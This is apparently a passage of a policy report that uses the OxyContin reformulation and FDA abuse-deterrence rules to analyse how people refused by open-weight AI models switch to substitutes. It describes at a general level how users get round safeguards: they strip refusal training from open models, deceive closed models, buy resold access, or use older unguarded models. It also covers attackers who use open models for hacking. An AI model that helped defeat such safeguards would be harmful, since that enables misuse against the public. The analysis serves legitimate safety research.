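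*Vital Signs* also cites more direct evidence against substitution, an analysis of 28 states from 2010 to 2012 in which falling death rates from prescription opioids were not associated with rising death rates from heroin. If people were simply exchanging one drug for the other, heroin death rates should have risen most in the states where prescription opioid death rates fell most.

### A survey of people who had misused OxyContin

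Comparisons between states can't show whether the people who died from heroin had ever taken OxyContin. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) instead analysed individual answers to the national household survey that Alpert and colleagues had used. It covered 81,400 adults who had misused a prescription painkiller by 2010. About 17,000 of them had misused OxyContin, and the other 64,400 had misused only other painkillers. The paper compared how drug use changed in the two groups after 2010.

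| In the past year | Had misused OxyContin, before and after | Had misused only other painkillers, before and after | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused a prescription painkiller | 55.8% to 41.9% | 29.7% to 23.8% | 0.79 |
| Used heroin | 5.6% to 7.4% | 0.5% to 0.7% | 1.01 |
| Used heroin for the first time | 1.7% to 1.7% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.42 |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds changed by the same proportion in both groups. The ratio of 0.42 for starting heroin means the odds among people who had misused OxyContin ended up 58% lower than if they had followed the comparison group's trend. Wolff and colleagues concluded that the new tablet reduced painkiller misuse without driving people to heroin. They suggested that cheaper and stronger heroin, fentanyl, or heavier use by existing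 heroin users might explain the deaths.

The result for starting heroin is the strongest evidence against displacement, though it is based on rare events and has a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.82. The result for heroin use is less clear. Its margin of error is 0.70 to 1.48, so the odds could have fallen by almost a third or risen by almost half.

Four of the nine researchers worked for the FDA, which had approved the new tablet and was promoting others like it. They said the views were their own. Their data and methods are open enough for others to check, and their published figures help explain why their conclusion differs from the economists'.

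### How surveys and death records can disagree

One reason for the disagreement is that proportional and absolute increases can point to different conclusions. Heroin use grew by about a third among people who had misused OxyContin and by about two-fifths in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is close to 1. But the increase was about 18 people per 1,000 in the OxyContin group and 2 per 1,000 in the other. If the reformulated tablet had no effect, the OxyContin group's larger absolute increase must be due to its much higher initial rate of heroin use. If other causes would have added a similar number of heroin users per 1,000 to each group, the figures suggest considerable displacement to heroin. This can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because Alpert and colleagues still found an effect when they measured proportional changes in heroin deaths.

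The survey also missed many of the people most likely to die. It excluded homeless people and people in institutions such as prisons, and it relied on respondents to report their own drug use. Because each year's sample was new, people who switched to heroin and died could not appear in later samples.

People who already use heroin can also start using more of it. A person who had taken OxyContin most days and heroin occasionally might have moved entirely to heroin in 2010. The survey would have counted that person as a heroin user both before and after the change, not as a new user, even though their risk of death had risen sharply. This is consistent with Wolff and colleagues' suggestion that people may have been using larger quantities. Such a switch would still be displacement if the new tablet caused it.

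Finally, the shift to heroin may have affected people who never misused OxyContin. Heroin dealers who gained business from former OxyContin users may have expanded and sold to others, including people who had misused different painkillers. A comparison between states would count any resulting deaths as an effect of the new tablet, but a comparison between the two survey groups would miss part of this effect because heroin use would rise in both.

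Powell and Pacula, in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found some support for this over a longer period. They concluded that the reformulation had helped illegal drug markets to grow and evolve, and that deaths from synthetic opioids rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Alpert and colleagues had hoped that the long-run effects might be better than the short-run ones, because a tablet that is harder to abuse could prevent people from becoming dependent. People who never become dependent have no habit to satisfy with another drug, so *r* should be lower for them. In the early years at least, any such benefit seems to have been smaller than the harm from the growing market.

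The evidence suggests that the new tablet caused a substantial part of the sudden rise in heroin deaths, on top of a slower rise that had already begun. The timing and the differences between states are hard to explain in any other way. The 80% estimate and the claim that heroin deaths exactly cancelled the benefit are much less certain.

### Opana ER as a legal substitute

Some people switched to another prescription opioid before they turned to heroin. Endo's Opana ER, whose own redesign later pushed users from snorting to injecting, was still easy to crush when Purdue reformulated OxyContin. In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) tracked both drugs using records of shipments to pharmacies, hospitals and doctors, adjusting quantities for strength.

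Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin was reformulated, an increase equal to about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. That share ranged from about 3% in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii to nearly 100% in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan. Some of the increase would have come from patients taking the drug as prescribed, but the main practical difference between the two products at the time was OxyContin's resistance to tampering.

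When Endo introduced a crush-resistant version of Opana ER in February 2012, use of the drug fell back to its earlier level. Heroin deaths then climbed in the states that had used the most Opana ER, even after allowing for their earlier use of OxyContin. Some people seem to have moved in stages, from OxyContin to Opana ER and then to heroin. Anyone who measured the effects in 2011 would have missed the second stage.

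This helps explain the 28-state analysis cited in *Vital Signs*. Where Opana ER was popular, deaths from prescription opioids kept rising while the drug remained easy to crush. A state could therefore have had many users who had switched from OxyContin without the fall in prescription-opioid deaths that the analysis tested for.

Graham and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if Opana ER use had stayed at its level before the OxyContin change:

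| Growth in deaths, 2009 to 2016 | Actual | Estimated without the rise in Opana ER |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription opioids | 41% | 3% |
| Heroin | 343% | 231% |
| All opioids | 111.5% | 62% |

These estimates probably overstate what blocking Opana ER would have achieved. The simulation removes the extra Opana ER use without moving any of its users to other drugs, although the rest of the study shows that people switched readily. Graham and colleagues recognise that Opana ER may have partly delayed moves to heroin that would have happened anyway, and suggest that it may also have increased the number of people who became dependent and later turned to heroin.

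Researchers have raised another problem with all the comparisons between states. Non-medical use of OxyContin was still growing in most of the country before 2010, so the comparisons can't show what would have happened if Purdue had kept selling the old tablet. They are better suited to estimating how the consequences would have differed if the reformulation had come when more or fewer people were misusing the drug. An earlier reformulation might have led fewer people to switch to other drugs, and a later one more.

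### Arrests, car theft and child maltreatment

Displacement can cause harms other than death. People who move from a prescribed drug to an illegal one risk arrest, and some may steal to pay for it. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, looked for such effects by applying the method of Alpert and colleagues to state records from 2001 to 2019.

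After the reformulation, arrests for drug offences rose by about 112 per 100,000 people more in the third of states with the most OxyContin misuse than in the third with the least. That difference is about 23% of the average rate before the reformulation, which was 477. States in the middle third had a smaller increase, as one would expect if users switching to other drugs caused the rise. But arrests also depend on how the police use their time, and a growing heroin problem may have led them to look harder for drugs.

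The evidence on car theft is weaker. In one model, each percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with an additional rise of 156 thefts per 100,000 by 2019, compared with an average of 386 before the change. But a simpler comparison between high- and low-misuse states showed no clear difference after adjusting for population and other policies. Zhao and Sun also reran the model as if the new tablet had arrived in 2006. The false date produced almost no effect on drug arrests, which supports the finding for arrests. For car theft, it produced estimates of up to 146 per 100,000, nearly as large as the estimate for the real date, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Thefts may already have been following different trends in high- and low-misuse states before the tablet changed.

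Zhao and Sun found no significant effect on child maltreatment or on the use of food pantries. This is somewhat reassuring, but both measures cover the whole population, so problems in a small number of families could easily go unnoticed. Records of maltreatment by caregivers who misused drugs would have been a better test, but they were not available for the whole period.

### Why displacement did so much harm

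Dependence made *r* high, because dependent people become ill when they stop taking opioids. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 148 people who used opioids in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 later moved to heroin or fentanyl. Many participants came through treatment and support services, so this proportion is much higher than it would be among all opioid users. But their accounts show what the switch was like for people who were already dependent.

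Many users said their doctors had cut off their prescriptions abruptly, and only one was offered a referral to drug treatment by a doctor who refused to prescribe an opioid. Users also said pills became gradually scarcer between about 2010 and 2016, as doctors prescribed less and the authorities closed pill mills. For these people, the new OxyContin tablet was one of several restrictions that arrived close together, so it is hard to attribute a particular person's switch to any one of them.

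Heroin was also cheap and increasingly easy to find. One man in Connecticut said he first bought it for $3 a bag, when a pill of similar strength cost $10. Some people still refused to switch, including a woman in rural Kentucky who turned down offers of heroin because friends had died from it. In rural Kentucky, 9 of the 20 people who had started with prescription opioids moved to heroin or fentanyl, compared with all 10 in urban Kentucky. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues suggest that heroin may have been harder to get in the rural area, although the people they interviewed there said it was widely available.

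The third condition was that heroin was more dangerous than the drug it replaced, which made *h* high. An OxyContin tablet contains a known dose, while the strength of street heroin varies between purchases. People who inject heroin can also catch HIV or hepatitis C. The danger grew after about 2014, when fentanyl spread through the heroin supply, so someone who switched to heroin in 2010 might have faced a much greater risk a few years later even if they never changed drugs again.

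A heroin shortage in Australia in 2001 had a different result. According to *Can abuse deterrent formulations make a difference?*, many people who had injected heroin switched to injecting cocaine or methamphetamine, and heroin overdoses fell. The comparison with OxyContin is imperfect, because heroin itself had become scarce and the overdose figures leave out any harm from the stimulants. Still, the fall in heroin overdoses suggests that how switching drugs affects deaths depends heavily on which drug people turn to.

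## Where people go when an open model refuses them

People who misuse a model seldom depend on it the way opioid users depend on their drug, but they can switch far more easily. They don't need a dealer, and many alternatives are free and take minutes to reach. People refused by one model could therefore commonly move to another, even if their desire to misuse it is weak.

### Five substitutes

| Substitute | Cost | Ability | Chance of being noticed |
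|---|---|---|---|
| A stripped copy of the same model | Free to download, but the user needs a suitable computer | Nearly the same | Low on a private machine |
| An older or less guarded open model | Free to download and often cheaper to run | Lower | Low on a private machine |
| A hosted service without refusals | A subscription | That of the model behind it | The operator can see requests but may not care |
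| A closed model that the user deceives or reaches through resold access | Usually the highest price per task | Highest | Substantial, because the provider can see requests |
| Ordinary search | Free | Depends on the user's skill | Low for a single search, though records may remain |

Price matters most to people who run long automated jobs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, compares the cost of using different models for the same hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The newer Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, against $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2. Refusals barely hindered the institute's tests of the open models, so an attacker who picks one may save money without having to remove its safeguards.

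The largest open models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, are too big for a home computer, so the realistic choice for most people is a smaller model or a hosted service. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings.

The substitutes also differ in who can see what the user is doing. A reseller may hide a customer's name from the company that runs a closed model, but the company still receives the requests and can close the reseller's account. When a user runs a stripped copy on a private machine, nobody else receives the requests. The operator of a hosted service can read everything and may hold the customer's payment details, but a business that sells access to a model that doesn't refuse has little reason to report anyone.

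### What one developer's safeguard is worth

A person whom one model refuses loses only the difference between that model and the best alternative that will help:

*value of the safeguard = harm possible with this model − harm possible with the best unguarded alternative*

Suppose someone could do 80 units of harm with a new model and 70 with an older one that refuses nothing. A perfect safeguard on the new model would prevent only 10 units, because the person could switch to the older model. If the older model allowed only 20 units of harm, the same safeguard would prevent 60. A safeguard therefore prevents the most harm on a model well ahead of other open models, and prevents less as they catch up.

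When refusal training is the safeguard, a refused user's best alternative is often a copy of the same model with that training removed. Once someone publishes such a copy, users lose almost no capability by switching to it, and the safeguard only adds the trouble of finding and running it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids this problem, because a copy without refusals still lacks the knowledge. The best alternative is then usually another developer's model.

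Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, lowered the model's score on the in-house hacking test by 9.5 percentage points. But an attacker could switch to DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%, only 4.8 points below the unfiltered Kimi.

The value of a safeguard also depends on what other developers do. Suppose that two open models would each allow 80 units of harm and the next best model would allow 50. If only one developer adds a lasting safeguard, misusers move to the other model and the safeguard prevents nothing. If both add one, the safeguards together prevent 30 units, but neither developer can force the other to take part. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

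Developers can also use this kind of comparison to justify a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI published the model after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a single release, but each release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next. If five releases in a row are each 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger grows by 28% in total.

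*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) rejects the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are pointless once any unguarded model is available, on the ground that it neglects harm reduction and rests on a mistaken view of how people adopt technology. The formula supports the paper's position up to a point. An old model doesn't improve by itself, so a safeguard on a newer one can keep misusers from benefiting from later progress, but only if the safeguard survives release and rivals are slow to publish something equally good.

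### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

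*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 tests, found a larger gap between open and closed models on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data, so private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

| What the tests measured | When | How far the best open models trailed |
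|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Various abilities, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Various abilities, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

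These gaps indicate roughly how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability out of reach before an open model offers it. They may understate the time since a developer first had a model with that ability, because developers also have unreleased models.

For the developer of an open model, the gap to other open models matters more than the gap to closed ones, and it can be small. On Raschka's index, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. If Moonshot had found a way to make Kimi's refusals permanent, a refused user could have removed Ergo's refusals instead and had a model that scored only 14 points lower on general ability.

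A gap in time or points doesn't translate directly into harm, because many tasks need only a certain level of skill. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the open model six to seven months behind in hacking, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A better model might save an attacker time or money, but GLM-5.3 is already good enough for this kind of attack.

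### How much of the benefit displacement cancels

The formula from the opioid case also applies to models. If a share *r* of the prevented uses moves to a substitute that does *h* times as much harm, the share of the safeguard's benefit that remains is *1 − rh*.

Suppose a safeguard prevents 1,000 uses that would each cause one unit of harm, and 90% of them move elsewhere (*r* = 0.9). If each substitute use is half as harmful (*h* = 0.5), displacement adds back 450 units and 55% of the benefit remains. If *h* is 1.2, displacement adds back 1,080 units and the safeguard does net harm. At this *r*, the benefit disappears once the substitute is about 11% more harmful than the original (*h* ≈ 1.11).

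The main reason to expect *h* to be below 1 is that a less capable model makes more mistakes and stops working on long tasks sooner. This matters a great deal to someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software, but probably very little to someone writing scam emails.

Losing a provider's monitoring raises *h*, but only for people who had a provider. Someone who switches from using an open model on its developer's website to running a stripped copy at home escapes any monitoring by that developer. If someone who was already running the model at home, unmonitored, tries to deceive a closed model instead, they come under a company's observation for the first time, which should lower *h*. Displacement from an open model can therefore make misuse easier to detect, whereas people who left OxyContin for heroin moved from a regulated product to an unregulated one.

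A stripped model may also lead to harm that the user didn't originally intend. A person who wanted explicit fiction now has a model that will also help with fraud. Customers who pay for a hosted service that doesn't refuse requests help keep it running for others, much as former OxyContin users may have helped heroin dealers expand.

None of the five substitutes seems many times more harmful than the original model, as heroin was compared with OxyContin. Most do the same thing equally well or less well. The larger threat to a model safeguard's value is probably a high *r* with an *h* close to 1, which would leave total harm almost unchanged.

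### Which models attackers use

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes NCSC officials saying that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model.) The NCSC had earlier forecast that most groups other than highly capable states would use or adapt existing commercial and open models.

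Attackers don't always pick the best open model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that many groups had managed well enough using older models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness.

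The officials said that the attacks used only known weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports their judgement that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. For attacks like these, an old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so *h* is close to 1 and a safeguard on the newest open model prevents little.

This doesn't show that refusals drove attackers to cheap models, since many may have chosen them for the price without trying anything else. Resold access is somewhat more suggestive, because someone who could openly buy an account might have less reason to use an illegal reseller. But people also use resellers to save money, hide their identity or get around restrictions on where a company sells its services.

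Some attackers still use closed models directly. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those whose methods it knew enough about. ISACA, a professional association, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Anthropic's Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in its operations. These attackers accepted the risk of being noticed, perhaps because they wanted the better model.

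Reports from a closed developer can't show how common that choice is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring. The reports also don't show what the owners of the 832 accounts did after losing them. They may have opened new accounts, moved to open models or stopped.

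Forum posts come closer to showing displacement, but they are isolated cases. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where one user, who wanted to make scam calls with AI, asked how to get around a model's safeguards. Another user recommended a program that strips safeguards from open models. The first user learned of a substitute after meeting an obstacle, but the exchange doesn't show whether they used it.

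### Stable Diffusion 2 and the users who kept the old version

The closest AI counterpart to the OxyContin reformulation is version 2 of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. The first versions, which came out between August and October 2022, were trained on lightly curated internet data that included sexual images. The company Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, which it released in November 2022.

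The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, justified the removal by arguing that an open model shouldn't contain both sexual content and images of children, because people could use it to make child abuse material. Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for an unrestricted model. Mostaque replied that people could add sexual content back through further training.

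Many users kept the old version. More than a year after the change, a Stanford report called an early version "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" (quoted in O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). David Thiel, who wrote the report, attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more filtered versions. Kamachee and colleagues quote a user who said people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual images.

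Their counts from Civitai, a website where people share modified image models, show how completely users rejected it. The numbers of non-sexual models below follow from the ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report:

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Sexual models built on it | Non-sexual models built on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x, unfiltered | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| 2.x, filtered | 186 | About 930 |
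| SDXL, released July 2023 | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Hardly anyone built sexual models on version 2, but few people built other kinds on it either. It had about 1/200 as many sexual models as version 1 and about 1/80 as many non-sexual ones. For every 100 non-sexual models, the number of sexual ones fell from 49 to 20. Kamachee and colleagues see in these figures a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, but most of the drop reflects people avoiding version 2 altogether.

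People had reasons besides the filter to avoid version 2. Stability AI had replaced the component that matches text with images, which made it worse at depicting celebrities and copying artists' styles. We can't tell from these counts whether someone stayed with version 1 to imitate artists or to make pornography.

The case supports displacement in that people who wanted sexual images kept using the unfiltered version 1 of Stable Diffusion, but it can't show how many tried version 2 and went back. Nobody could withdraw version 1 the way Purdue stopped shipping the old OxyContin. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The filter therefore withheld from these users only whatever improvement version 2 would have offered.

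Sexual use grew again with SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images, though the company didn't disclose the details. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that filtering had reduced but not eliminated explicit images in version 2.1, and that SDXL produced fewer of them than earlier versions in the paper's tests. The SDXL result is compatible with the growth in sexual use, because an image model's response to a request doesn't determine what users can train it to produce.

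Misuse later moved between websites and between kinds of model. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. In late 2025 people used the image editor of Grok, a closed model from xAI, to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Having an identifiable account apparently deterred few of them when the tool was easy to use.

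### How researchers could measure displacement between models

No published study appears to have measured displacement between AI models the way economists measured it for OxyContin. Nobody has comparable records for models that people run at home, but companies that host many models can see some users switch between them within a single account.

Suppose such a company plans to introduce stricter refusals on one popular open model. It could do so in stages, choosing at random which accounts get the change first. Everyone would receive the stricter version within a few months, and nobody would have less protection than before. Until then, the accounts still waiting would serve as a control group. Researchers would count harmful answers from every model on the service, not just the one that changed.

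In an invented example, the change prevents 600 harmful answers a month from the stricter model, but the same accounts get 240 more harmful answers a month from other models on the service. *r* is then at least 240/600, or 0.4, and the true figure is higher if some people moved to places the company can't see, as some will have. An anonymous survey could ask users what they did after their last refusal, as Cicero and Ellis asked people who had used the old OxyContin. If the company estimates from the answers that another 120 uses a month moved to private machines, *r* rises to 0.6.

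To estimate *h*, graders could score each answer's uplift without knowing which model wrote it. The estimate would also need to account for the chance that someone notices the misuse. If *h* were 0.5, 70% of the benefit would remain.

People with the most to hide would be the least likely to answer a survey truthfully, and one person may hold several accounts. The comparison would also miss the effect of a growing market on people who never encountered the stricter refusals. To measure that effect, researchers could compare online communities that had relied on the model to different degrees, much as Alpert and colleagues compared states. They would need to start collecting data before the change, since they can't reconstruct afterwards what people had asked models on their own machines.

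## How drug regulators credited abuse deterrence

Regulators usually have to judge a safeguard before anyone can measure how many people it deters or what the others switch to. They decide how much regulatory credit to give the product, meaning how much to lower their estimate of its risk because of the safeguard. An opioid maker that earns credit from the FDA can describe the safeguard on the product's label.

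The FDA's 2015 guidance explains how a company can show that its product meets the agency's standard of meaningful, though incomplete, deterrence. The guidance isn't legally binding, and companies can propose other ways of meeting the legal requirements.

### The four categories of evidence

The FDA generally expects three categories of studies before approval and a fourth after the product goes on sale.

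In Category 1 studies, laboratory staff try to defeat the product. They start with simple methods, move to more sophisticated ones, and stop once they succeed. They record how much effort this took, so the result measures how hard the deterrent is to remove. They also test what patients might do innocently, such as cutting a tablet that is hard to swallow.

Category 2 studies measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, and how quickly, after someone tampers with the product. Speed matters because drugs that act faster are generally more attractive to abuse. If tampering doesn't change the blood levels, the company may not need Category 3 studies of swallowing and snorting.

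In Category 3, experienced opioid users compare the altered product with an ordinary version of the drug and a placebo. They rate how much they like each one from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The FDA recommends calculating each person's reduction in liking as

*reduction = (C − T) ÷ (C − 50) × 100%*

where *C* is the person's highest rating for the ordinary drug and *T* is the highest rating for the deterrent version. If *C* is 85 and *T* is 64, the reduction is 21 ÷ 35, or 60%. The agency advises against using the person's placebo rating in place of 50, because a product would then look better whenever someone happened to like the placebo. With a placebo rating of 70, the same two drug ratings would give an absurd reduction of 140%.

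The company chooses in advance how large a reduction must be to count. It can then test whether more than half of the participants had a reduction at least that large, in addition to comparing the average ratings.

Category 4 studies examine whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death fall after a product goes on the market. The FDA wants several studies that represent the whole country or large parts of it, and at least one that covers a high-risk group such as known drug abusers. The studies should measure both overall abuse and abuse by each route, and compare the product with other opioids. Street prices and similar information can support these studies but can't replace them.

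The first three categories provide evidence about how hard a product is to defeat and how rewarding it is once defeated. They can't measure displacement, because participants in a drug-liking trial can't buy heroin instead. The FDA acknowledged that it had limited data linking results before approval to abuse after approval, and asked for more research on the link.

### Why the FDA compares products and sets no minimum

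The FDA says that companies can generally establish abuse deterrence only by comparing one product with another, because a laboratory result means little by itself. A tablet that takes ten minutes to defeat could be the most or the least resistant to abuse on the market.

The first abuse-deterrent version of a drug can be compared with the ordinary version, but later ones should be compared with an approved deterrent version. A new product that is easier to manipulate than an approved deterrent one may not qualify for a deterrence claim, even if it is much harder to manipulate than an ordinary tablet.

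The FDA set no minimum for how much a product must reduce abuse because it expected products to keep improving. A reduction that seemed meaningful one year might seem too small a few years later, so the agency considers all the evidence together.

Because the standard is so flexible, a company can't know beforehand what result will be good enough, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the FDA has treated two products alike. The agency's advisers had the same difficulty when they judged OxyContin in 2020.

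### What each kind of evidence allows a label to claim

The guidance includes sample label wording for different combinations of evidence:

| Evidence | What the sample label claims | What the label must admit |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | The product is expected to deter injection | People can still abuse it by swallowing or snorting |
| Categories 1 and 2 | It is expected to deter injecting, snorting and swallowing | People can still swallow it intact to abuse it |
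| Categories 2 and 3, for a pill containing an antagonist | It is expected to deter injecting, snorting and swallowing | People can still abuse it by all three routes |
| Category 4 plus earlier studies | Abuse of the product has fallen in the community | People can still inject or snort it, and it doesn't deter swallowing it intact |

Claims based only on the first three categories can say that a product is "expected to deter" abuse, but not that it has been observed to reduce abuse. They must also warn that the studies may not fully predict abuse after approval. The FDA may require a company to revise its label if later studies don't confirm the expected benefit, if abuse shifts to a more dangerous route, or if users learn to defeat the product.

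Even the strongest sample claim covers only abuse of the named product. It could be true of a tablet whose former users had switched to heroin, so it wouldn't show that total harm had fallen.

Labels can also include negative results. The label for Apadaz, a combination painkiller approved in 2018, describes studies in which the drug didn't show the expected deterrent properties. In a briefing document, the FDA (2018) explains that doctors need to know about such results when they choose a drug.

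A product may lack an abuse-deterrence claim for reasons other than failing a test. The first label for Arymo ER, a morphine tablet, left out evidence that it could deter snorting because a competing product, Morphabond ER, had temporary exclusivity. The evidence appeared on Arymo's label after the exclusivity expired.

### The rule for generic copies

A generic that is easier to abuse than the abuse-deterrent brand-name pill it copies could undo that pill's benefit, because people who wanted to abuse the drug could seek out the generic. The FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid Drug Products* (2017) therefore recommends that manufacturers show that a generic is no less abuse-deterrent than the original by any potential route of abuse, including routes that the original's label doesn't claim to deter.

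The generic's manufacturer tests its product and the original in tiers of increasingly complex or difficult manipulation. Within each tier, it finds the most effective way to manipulate each product, then compares the results. The generic can use a different design as long as it performs at least as well.

If at least half of the original's opioid can be extracted within 30 minutes in a given tier of testing, the FDA treats the original as having no deterrence in that tier and recommends no further comparison there. Where laboratory tests aren't reliable enough, as with snorting, the manufacturer may need to compare blood levels of the drug in people.

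The rule is meant to protect both safety and access to cheaper drugs, but it adds work for generic manufacturers. By November 2017, the FDA had approved ten brand-name opioids with deterrence labels and no generics (Mezher, 2017, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids: FDA Finalizes Guidance for Generics*). The FDA's current page on these drugs has a section for approved generics.

### The 2013 decision on OxyContin

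The FDA had already applied this approach to OxyContin while its guidance was still a draft. On 16 April 2013, it approved a label describing the new tablet's abuse-deterrent properties and said it would not approve generic copies of the original.

The FDA concluded that studies of the abuse-deterrent OxyContin tablet after its launch "suggest, but do not confirm" a reduction in abuse by routes other than swallowing. Pink Sheet's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible* reports that the label included only laboratory and drug-liking studies. The FDA therefore credited the tablet mainly because it expected the tablet to deter abuse.

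The risks of the original OxyContin tablet became harder to justify once there was an equally effective version that was less easily abused. The FDA's notice didn't consider whether people who could no longer abuse OxyContin had moved to heroin.

According to the FDA's *Purdue Pharma L.P.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2013), Purdue asked the agency in a letter of 19 March 2013 to withdraw approval of the company's own former product. Purdue said that no label or safety programme could make the product's benefits outweigh its risks.

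The decision was worth a great deal to Purdue because the patent on the original expired the same day, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, an analysis of company documents, reports that Purdue's interest in deterrent designs revived as federal requirements tightened. This commercial motive makes independent evidence for the safety argument more important, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

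The FDA reached the opposite decision on Opana ER that year. It ruled that Endo had not withdrawn the original tablet for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so generic versions could remain on sale. RAPS notes that Opana ER already faced generic competition, so barring the original design would have taken existing products off the market. The FDA didn't give this as a reason for treating the drugs differently.

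### Ten labels and no confirmed reduction

By October 2018, the FDA had approved abuse-deterrence labels for ten opioids, nine of them extended-release. Targiniq and Arymo ER had been discontinued, and the approvals for Troxyca ER and Vantrela ER had been withdrawn. That left OxyContin, Embeda, Hysingla ER, Morphabond ER, Xtampza ER and the immediate-release RoxyBond. Embeda's maker discontinued it in 2019.

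No product appears to have earned a claim based on Category 4 evidence. The FDA's *Report on Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Formulations and Access Barriers Under Medicare*, submitted to Congress in about 2020, said companies had not completed any of the required studies. OxyContin probably came closest later that year, when the advisers' votes supported only the claim about routes other than swallowing. The FDA didn't ask them to vote on changing the label.

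The evidence is thin partly because low sales made the products' effects hard to detect. Without better evidence, insurers and doctors had little reason to choose a more expensive product, so sales stayed low. OxyContin was the main exception because Purdue replaced a widely used tablet all at once.

### What deterrence cost

Under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, a prescription for a long-acting opioid with a deterrence label cost an average of $566 in 2018, compared with $67 for a generic without one, according to the FDA. Deterrent products made up a third of the programme's long-acting opioid prescriptions, but their total cost was more than four times that of the generics.

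The deterrent technology may not account for most of this difference. Brand-name long-acting opioids without a deterrence label cost even more, averaging $723 per prescription. The products contain different drugs and doses, so the averages don't isolate the price of a safeguard. Still, they are some evidence that generic competition could make abuse-deterrent opioids much cheaper.

In 2017, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US group that assesses the value of medical treatments, examined whether abuse-deterrent opioids were worth the expense. *Abuse Deterrent Opioids: A Hard Sell*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that ICER reviewed 26 observational studies of OxyContin. Abuse of the drug fell by 12% to 75% in those studies after the tablet changed, but abuse of other opioids also rose in some of them.

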